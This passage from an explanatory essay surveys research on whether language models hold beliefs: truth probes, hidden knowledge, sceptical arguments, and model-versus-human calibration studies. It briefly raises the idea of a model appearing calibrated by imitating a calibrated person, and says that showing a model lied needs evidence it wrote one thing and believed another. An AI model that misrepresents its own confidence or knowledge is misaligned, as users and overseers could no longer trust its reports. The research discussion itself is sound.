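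To answer a new question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result. Its accuracy on a test set therefore cannot fall below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The researchers note that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused the drop, so the result isn't clear evidence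 that the model knew the right answers when it gave false ones.

### What else can satisfy the loss

The loss measures only how the two probabilities relate to each other, not whether they match the facts. A probe that gives 1 to every "Yes" version and 0 to every "No" version has a loss of exactly zero, although it is right only as often as "Yes" is the right answer. Step 3 is meant to prevent this, and the method depends on whether that step works.

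Better data would not remove the problem, because many properties besides truth behave consistently under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement x and any property P:

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could do as well on the loss as one that tracked truth. So could a probe that tracked the opinions of one consistent person.

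The loss also makes CCS unsuitable for measuring credence. If a model gave a claim a 60% chance, a probe that output 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss almost to zero. Unlike the Brier score, the loss is not a proper scoring rule, so CCS can at best show whether the model treats the claim as more likely true than false.

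### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. They began with labelled probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell, who had assembled thousands of statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Following Azaria and Mitchell's procedure, they trained the probes on all but one of the topics and tested them on the remaining one, where the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann then retested the probes after inserting "not" into some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives ranges because they took activations from three of the model's later layers.

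| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated companies | About scientific facts | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The probes scored below 50% on negated scientific facts, and a probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%. The probes' readings therefore seem to have depended partly on something like how well the words go together, which indicates truth only when statements don't contain "not". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated company statements to the training set helped only a little.

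CCS did no better when the philosophers trained it on pairs of simple sentences and their negations. Its loss fell close to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its average reading was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages should have prevented.

These results count heavily against the particular probes, but much less against the idea that models represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann say this too. They regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question, and they expected more varied training data to produce better probes.

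### Stronger evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, addressed this challenge using LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. They used short, uncontroversial statements and trained some probes on both statements and their opposites, which generalised better because they could not rely on how well the words go together. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about the English meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

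Marks and Tegmark included negated statements partly to check whether the probes simply detect likely text. The most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. For their negated city statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to recognise likely text performed worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on such datasets, so the activations hold information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

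They also tested whether the models used a candidate truth direction, by shifting the activations along it while the models labelled Spanish translations as true or false. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, if the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled real truths, or the reverse. The most effective directions came from the simplest kind of probe, which subtracts the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction of this kind learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Directions from standard labelled probes scored only 0.33 and 0.52, and those from CCS 0.31 and 0.73, although all three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. An accurate probe can therefore detect a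 pattern that has much less influence on the model's answers, as the example of the uncle suggested.

Two problems limit what we can conclude. First, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text with no factual content also scored 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because true translations are also the probable ones. Second, Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". That distinction matters most for judging reliability, because a representation of common belief would be wrong wherever most people are wrong.

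*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a system trained only to predict text could come to represent truth. It describes a one-layer model trained on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later developed a direction separating true from false. If large models learn the distinction in the same way, it may begin as a distinction between accurate and inaccurate kinds of text, which would explain why truth is hard to isolate from the features that usually accompany it.

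### Knowledge that a model does not state

If belief is internal, a model may know things it doesn't say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a measurable claim. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by comparing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counting how often some score ranks the correct one higher:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

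The score can come from an external measure, such as token probability or P(True), or from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe's K was higher than the best external score in every case, by an average of 40%, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

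One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a token probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a perfect K does not amount to a confident belief, since the probe rated even its top answer more likely false than true.

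In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. These are doubtful cases of belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. A ranking that never affects what the model writes fails the standard of use, at least for that task. The probe was also trained on labelled examples and the external scoring methods were not, so part of the gap between them may reflect that training rather than knowledge the model could use.

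Another approach to the problem is to study what models can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic introduced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), mainly studies the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how small changes to the activations at each layer alter the chance that the model will produce a given word, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This let them list the words the model is disposed to say at any moment, even if it doesn't say them.

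In one experiment, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". The reportable component makes up 6–7% of the variation in a concept's representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation.

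Much of what a model represents may therefore influence its writing without the model being able to report it. For example, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" appeared on the list only if the researchers had asked when the events took place. This could help to explain hidden knowledge, though the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tests the connection. The method is limited as a measure of belief because it detects only single words. Finding "soccer" among the activations shows that the model represents soccer, but not whether it believes any claim about soccer.

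### What a comparison with people can use

Herrmann and Levinstein liken a probe to a brain scan that would show whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about. Studies of human calibration and forecasting score what people say or choose and do not use such scans, so a comparison between humans and models has internal evidence only for the model.

If the four standards define belief, they conflict with how we credit people with beliefs. Nobody doubts that people have beliefs about umbrellas, although no one has altered a person's representation of umbrellas to see whether their advice gets worse. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this problem by proposing the standards only for language models, where the evidence is different. But if answers and choices are enough to credit a person with a belief, a difference between a model studied with probes and a person studied by interview may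 come from the methods used to measure them.

Gekhman and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. On average, their models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose from 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and making sure the correct answer was among the candidates raised it to 32.0%. A person who got 25% right from memory would score above the first two figures and below the third, but would have had no list of answers to choose from.

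Researchers could measure K for people as well. K requires only a score for each candidate answer, so people could rate the candidates for the Volvo question, and their K could be compared with the K calculated from the model's stated ratings. This would also show how often people recognise an answer that they couldn't recall. Three of the other checks have behavioural versions that work for both people and models: whether a respondent who accepts a statement also rejects its negation, whether this consistency holds across subjects, and whether the respondent acts on the claim when a later choice depends on it.

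Probes are still useful for explaining the model's contribution to the result. If the model answers "BMW" although a probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, better ways of eliciting answers might correct the mistake. If the probe also ranks "BMW" first, the model may lack the information. Both cases get the same accuracy score because the user receives the same false answer.

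## The view that models have no beliefs to compare

Scoring a model's answers and probing its activations both assume that the model may have beliefs. Some sceptics say the word "belief" doesn't fit a system that only predicts text. Others accept that models may have credences but doubt that current methods measure them. If either group is right, saying "this model is more overconfident than people" compares a person's state of mind with a different kind of thing, even if the figures are correct.

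### Belief and contact with the world

People talk about belief mostly in situations where someone can find out how things are and act on the result. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives the example of a pot that may be full of water. If you ask a friend whether it is, she can walk over and look inside. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this, however well it converses, so Shanahan thinks "belief" in its full sense doesn't apply to it.

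His claim is about how to use the word "belief", and he takes no position on what models ultimately are. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for what a model says, even when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He does not object to casually saying that ChatGPT "thinks" something, which often helps to make sense of a conversation. Schwitzgebel's term belief* similarly marks a difference from the human case.

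How well the word fits depends on the system, and Shanahan describes several that come progressively closer to its ordinary use:

- The bare network encodes knowledge, but it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.
- A simple chatbot adds a program that samples tokens repeatedly and takes turns with the user. It has behaviour to interpret, but it cannot check anything outside the conversation.
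- A model that accepts images, retrieves web pages or runs code has some access to the world.
- A model that controls a robot, or a figure in a simulated 3D world, can act on objects and observe what happens.

Many current assistants search the web and run code, so by Shanahan's standard his argument applies less strongly to them than to a text-only chatbot. But access to the world does not guarantee that a system's answers depend on it. For example, a system that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the background.

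By this argument, a study that turns search off to test what a model can answer from memory removes the feature that best supports calling its answers beliefs. The same restriction matters less for a person, who can look things up afterward and change her mind.

### Assistants as characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a different reason for caution. A developer can turn a text predictor into a chatbot by placing a hidden passage before the user's first message. The passage describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant and includes sample dialogue, and the network continues it with what such a character would plausibly say. It answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because that is what the character would say. On this account, the character appears to have beliefs, as a character in a play does, but the network producing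 the text has none.

The network also does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and his co-authors compare this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, and the other player tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can play without picking an object, by making each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A stated confidence could likewise be a figure that fits the conversation rather than a report of an earlier state. The researchers point out that the chatbot could easily avoid the problem in the game by writing the object down where the user can't see it. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply could do this there.

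The role-play account also explains some errors differently. Suppose a model has no search tool and its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. It may say that France, the 2018 winners, are the reigning champions. A person who said this would probably hold an outdated belief. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing the part of a knowledgeable person in 2018. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so we can't use an accuracy score to tell which is right.

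The account best fits networks that have had no post-training, and Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on these. They also accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant once a system can affect the world, for example by sending email.

Recent work on Moore's paradox gives the sceptic some more evidence. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Asserting something presents you as believing it, so the second half clashes with what the first implies. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such sentences, spoken by a fictional character, Robin. The models mostly ranked them as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. The absurdity disappears if Robin reads "The side gate is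 closed" from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it, and this context raised the models' acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't.

The researchers then asked the models what a speaker could say in a given situation and, separately, which situations a speaker could be in after saying something. The two sets of judgements did not match. When asked what a speaker could say who had evidence for a claim but believed the opposite, the models chose only the denial of the claim. Yet when given the paradoxical sentence, they accepted that its speaker could be in that same situation. Some models named Moore in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases, which suggests that they were recalling discussions of the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement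 on speakers". The tests concern Robin, so they don't show whether a model believes its own assertions, but they show that a model can judge talk of belief much as people do without consistently working out what the speaker believes.

### Whether credences exist and methods detect them

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers say "the model is 75% confident", they generally mean it as a literal claim, which can be false. Treating the 75% as shorthand for something uncontroversial, such as a token probability, would avoid the dispute but change what researchers mean. A token probability concerns which word comes next, whereas researchers report confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed *Fight Club*. Researchers also say they want models to be honest, and warn that a model could appear calibrated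 by imitating a calibrated person. This warning assumes that the model has its own level of confidence, which the imitation might misrepresent.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment described in text, but so might learned patterns in language. The information about truth that probes find in activations could in principle come from some other attitude, such as a desire whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like representation might only separate true from false, without degrees in between.

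They also argue that the usual methods could fail even if credences exist. A stated percentage is one random draw from several figures the model might have given. Asking many times reveals the whole spread, but the spread depends on the temperature setting. If xₖ is the network's raw score for token k and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Suppose a model answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "Yes" to 84%, and raising it to 2 reduces "Yes" to 60%. The network is the same throughout, yet a researcher who measured credence by agreement among repeated answers would get results 24 points apart. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but they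 know of no mechanism that would ensure the resulting spread of answers reflects a credence.

### Whether there is a stable respondent

Researchers who give people a questionnaire assume that the same respondent answers throughout and that the answers depend mainly on the content of the questions. If a model's confidence changed with trivial differences in wording, or came from a fixed habit of answering, there would be no respondent comparable to a person.

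Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested how wording affects the confidence of 11 models, using ten methods of estimating confidence and 1,000 factual questions from each of four datasets. They kept each question fixed, used ten versions of the instructions around it, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied among answers with the same meaning. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation averaged about 1 percentage point for stated confidence and 5 points for P(True). This is evidence for a stable respondent, although rewording the questions themselves would have been a harder test.

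Another of their results supports the sceptic. They sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. On the science questions, the average difference was only 0.03 for stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.18 for P(True). A model like this might assign 90% confidence to "George Eliot" as the author of *Romola* and nearly 90% to "Elizabeth Gaskell", though at most one can be right.

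The usual scores can miss this fault. Xia and colleagues simulated a respondent whose confidence is based on the known difficulty of each question, not on the answer it gave, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same confidence. Its scores still look like those of someone who can assess their own answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.01, an AUC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.17. A credence is confidence in a particular claim, so steady figures that don't depend on the claim are poor evidence of one. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), who promote a rival type of model, go further in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* and hold that language models learn how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

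Clinical psychologists check for fixed habits of answering before they interpret a personality questionnaire. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted these checks from two clinical tests and applied them to 20 models. Each model completed 524 items and, after each answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Six indices measured patterns that would make these choices uninformative, such as keeping nearly every wrong answer, withdrawing most right ones, or always choosing the same option.

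Four models failed the screening, two gave borderline results and 14 passed. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so whether it kept an answer was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was right. Among the 16 models that didn't fail, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was weak, averaging 0.18.

DeepSeek-R1 failed for a different reason. It tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones, which gave it a correlation of −0.80. On 37% of the items it got right, it withdrew its answer but still bet on it. Its choices were therefore highly informative if read in reverse, perhaps because it misinterpreted the options. So a failed screening doesn't prove that a model has no usable confidence. A pass is also limited evidence, since a simulated respondent that kept a random 80% of its answers passed. Cacioli says the reference values need to be replicated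 on other models.

A sceptic may object that the models' choices are trained habits and not reports of an inner state. Cacioli accepts this and says that the screening tests only whether the choices track correctness. Psychologists developed these checks because people give distorted answers, so instability is not peculiar to machines. People's answers also shift with the wording of a question, and Keeling and Street add that any single report of confidence is an unreliable guide to a person's credence. A fair comparison would reword the questions for people and models alike and screen both by the same rules.

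### Recognising what other people believe

Critics of language models also cite the models' difficulty in telling belief from fact. The main evidence comes from KaBLE, a test introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024). It uses 500 true sentences in ten subjects and 500 false ones made by small alterations. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994". Each of the 1,000 sentences appears in 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions. In one of these, a user says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asks "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The right answer is yes, because the user has just said so, but GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined.

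The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models. The table shows how much less often models acknowledged a false belief than a true one, as reported in Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

| Models | "I believe that…" | "Mary believes that…" |
|---|---|---|
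| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

KaBLE's belief questions test whether a model recognises beliefs that other people express, not what the model itself believes. A respondent could fail them despite having accurate beliefs about knuckles, and a simple program could pass by searching for the user's earlier statement. The small drop for Mary suggests that newer models can usually separate what someone believes from what is true, but less reliably when that person is the user.

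Part of the reason may be that models try to correct the user, Nature Asia reports. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says a system should register what the speaker believes and only then check whether it is true.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. The models correctly acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs expressed with "believe", "think" and similar verbs. An instruction to check the facts reduced this to 37.2%, and an instruction not to check them raised it to 80.7%. Much of the failure therefore came from the models answering "Is it true?" instead of "Do I believe it?" Accuracy also depended on the wording of the belief. It was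 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower after "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

### Scores without belief

Even if the sceptics are right, a reliability score can still be useful. A computer simulation of the atmosphere can produce well-calibrated rain forecasts, and we don't have to suppose that it has beliefs. Keeling and Street make a similar point about work on misinformation, arguing that if the aim is to give users calibrated probabilities, it doesn't matter whether those probabilities reflect credences. Suppose that when a model gives an answer with 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time, while a person who gives the same confidence is right 75% of the time. Someone with a similar question has reason to give the model's "90%" more weight, whatever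 produced it.

Claims about deception depend much more on whether the model has beliefs. To show that a model lied, a researcher needs evidence that it wrote one thing and believed another. Shanahan and colleagues therefore hold that a chatbot can neither deceive deliberately nor state a falsehood in good faith, although it can play a character who does either. The same difficulty affects the claim that a model, like a person, defends a conclusion because it wants that conclusion to be true. An experiment may show that the model's answers shift as a person's would without showing that they shift for the same reason.

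## Whether confidence matches accuracy in models and in people

A user can rely on a model's confidence if it matches the model's accuracy, whether or not it reflects a belief. Models and people both tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. How well calibrated models are compared with people depends on the task. In studies of models from 2023 to 2025, some models were about as well calibrated as people on the same task, while others overstated their accuracy by several times as much as people did.

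### Overconfidence in people

Psychologists have known since a 1977 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff that people become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues, drawing on work by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) among others, consider noise the simplest explanation. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but people can judge difficulty only roughly, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy.

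Suppose someone's confidence varies only half as much as their accuracy. On questions they get right 55% of the time, they are 65% confident, and on questions they get right 95% of the time, they are 85% confident. They are overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones. Researchers who used only the hard questions would conclude that this person is generally overconfident, although over an equal mix of hard and easy questions their average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

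Other psychologists attribute overconfidence more to motives, such as wanting to think well of oneself. If it comes mainly from motives, language models might not show it, but if it comes from noise, they should show the same pattern as people.

Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others, and overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth. People can overestimate their own performance while underrating themselves relative to others, or the reverse. They know little about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their guesses about others stay closer to a typical score. On a hard test where everyone gets 3 out of 10, a person might guess 5 for herself and 6 for everyone else. She overestimates her score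 but wrongly thinks she did worse than the others. On an easy test where everyone gets 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her score but wrongly thinking she did better than they did.

Most studies of models measure how sure a model is of a single answer. Michael and colleagues point out that this measure can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too certain of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Researchers can separate them by asking for a predicted test score and for confidence in that prediction. A student who is certain she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score and is also overprecise.

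### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table shows how much this gap depends on the questions. Each figure is an average of the models' individual results.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
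|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | 25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | 17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's lifespan | 53% | 61% | 7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |

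Weighting the six sets equally gives an average confidence of 80% and an average accuracy of 73%, so the overall figure depends on the weighting. The hard-easy effect is clearer, since the models were underconfident on the two sets they found easiest and most overconfident on the logic puzzles.

On the logic puzzles, confidence was also a poor guide to which model was more accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was right 38% of the time and stated 90% confidence, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82%. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed those that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

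In HaluEval, about half of the supplied answers were false, so a good judge's confidence should have averaged about 52%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% and o3 averaged 54%. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of framing raises a model's confidence, so some of the error may come from the framing rather than from difficulty recognising false answers.

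### Setting the difficulty with lifespans

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so they can't show that difficulty alone causes the effect. Sung and colleagues (2025) tried to control difficulty in GRACE, a test for comparing model and human calibration, by varying how much context a question supplies. Michael and colleagues object that nobody knows how much each piece of context changes the difficulty, and they designed LifeEval to avoid this problem.

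In LifeEval, the model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It predicts their age at death and states how confident it is that the prediction will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the task harder without changing anything else. US government life tables, which list the risk of dying at each age, supply the actual probability that the prediction is close enough. For a predicted age k and a permitted error of r years, it is:

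p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that someone of that sex and current age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare confidence with a known probability for each answer, whereas other tests require estimating a success rate from many answers.

With a permitted error of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability of being correct was 9.6%. With a permitted error of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The predictions were good, with an average chance of being correct of about 53%, compared with 56.8% for the best possible predictions. The miscalibration therefore came mainly from the confidence the models stated.

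The stated confidence of reasoning models correlated much more strongly with the actual probability than that of ordinary chat models, with an average correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to their 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

The researchers also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which they defined as 1 minus the best achievable probability. A model that made good predictions but always stated the same confidence would have a slope of about 1, because each point of lost accuracy would add a point of overconfidence. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

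Some models may have been well calibrated because they had memorised the life tables, rather than because they could judge the limits of their knowledge. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of memorisation in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence in 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in only one answer from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 3.7's slope was 0.18 in the 692 answers where Claude Sonnet 4 found no sign of the tables, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o in the answers where it likewise showed no sign of them.

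It is unclear whether reasoning itself improves calibration, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways. Some results suggest the opposite. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at telling which were right. LifeEval may favour reasoning because a model can work out the probability it needs to report, whereas on a factual question it may only build a longer case for its first answer.

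### People and models on the same task

Michael and colleagues didn't test any people, so their comparison with human overconfidence relies on earlier research. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They used an algorithm to generate yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, so the models would have to reason out the answers. All five models were overconfident, by about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 and up to 60 for GPT-3.5. The models' average confidence was similar, so the weaker models were more overconfident mainly because they were wrong more often.

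People recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of the same set. They were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average, so they were overconfident by only 4 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as these people, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the difference in overconfidence.

The people were better calibrated overall because they often admitted to having no idea. They gave nearly 35% of their answers with 50% confidence, and 54% of those were right. When they were completely certain, they were right only 81% of the time, about the same as the better models. The models became more overconfident as their confidence fell. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence came with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy.

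Sun and colleagues see this as a strong form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge fail to recognise how little they know. They suggest that a person may notice that a question is about Roman history and remember knowing little about it, while a model has no such signal. The results also fit a simpler description, that the models compress their confidence into the top of the scale. If a model reliably gives 90% to answers it is much less sure of than usual, it has identified its doubtful answers but given them the wrong number, and a user who knew its record could correct for this.

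In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a task about the future. They asked 502 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, to predict American football games during the 2023–24 season. After each week's predictions, the people and chatbots estimated how many they had got right.

| Respondent | Games predicted correctly | Estimated share correct | Average weekly error of the estimate |
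|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

As a group, the people were slightly underconfident, but individuals made large errors in both directions. ChatGPT's estimates were closer to the truth than a typical person's. With about 14 games a week, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an average error of about 10 points, so ChatGPT did about as well as anyone could expect. It did so by giving almost the same estimate every week. Each chatbot produced only nine or ten weekly results, too few to establish small differences.

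Cash and colleagues also studied a drawing game, factual questions and predictions of other events. According to Liu and colleagues, the chatbots were mostly overconfident across these tasks and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* adds that overconfidence persisted across versions as companies updated the chatbots during the two years of data collection.

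The hard-easy effect may differ between models and people. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave science questions at high school, college and expert level to three models from 2024. GPT-4o answered 95% of the high school biology questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 3 points. On expert chemistry it answered 35% correctly, with a calibration error of 49 points. All three models' confidence varied less with difficulty than that of the people Moore and Healy studied. But Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's questions, so the models and the people took different tests, which makes the result weaker evidence than a comparison on shared questions.

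They also found a simple way to improve the models' calibration on hard questions. They showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could get right, instead of asking it for answers with confidence figures. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert chemistry fell from 49 to 16 points. On easier questions, the method sometimes made calibration worse. Claude 3 Sonnet's error on high school biology, for example, rose from 2 to 11 points. The method may work partly by lowering confidence generally, which helps only where confidence was too high.

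### Why the size of the gap varies so much

Michael and colleagues found average overconfidence of 9 points, while Sun and colleagues found 20 to 60 points. Question difficulty can explain much of this gap. The first study included two easy question sets on which the models were underconfident, which partly offset their overconfidence on the other sets. The second used reasoning questions that even the better models often got wrong.

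Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its results depended heavily on the questions. In the first study alone, it ranged from 14 points of underconfidence on reading comprehension to 50 points of overconfidence on the logic puzzles. A researcher could get almost any result in that range by choosing different questions.

The type of question and the choice of models also matter. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions, particularly the science ones, had probably appeared in the models' training data, whereas Sun and colleagues generated theirs to avoid this. Michael and colleagues also included newer reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the largest figure in Sun and colleagues' study came from GPT-3.5, which was already old. In a 2026 review of the field, Liu and colleagues conclude that small models are overconfident on nearly all tasks and larger ones mainly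 on hard tasks. The difference between 4 points for people and 20 for o1 therefore applies to particular questions and to a model that newer ones have since replaced.

### How training affects calibration

Text prediction tends to produce calibrated probabilities, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. During this first stage of training, the penalty for each piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives 80% to a kind of continuation that occurs only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.78, and lowering its probability to 60% would reduce this to 0.67. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the actual frequencies.

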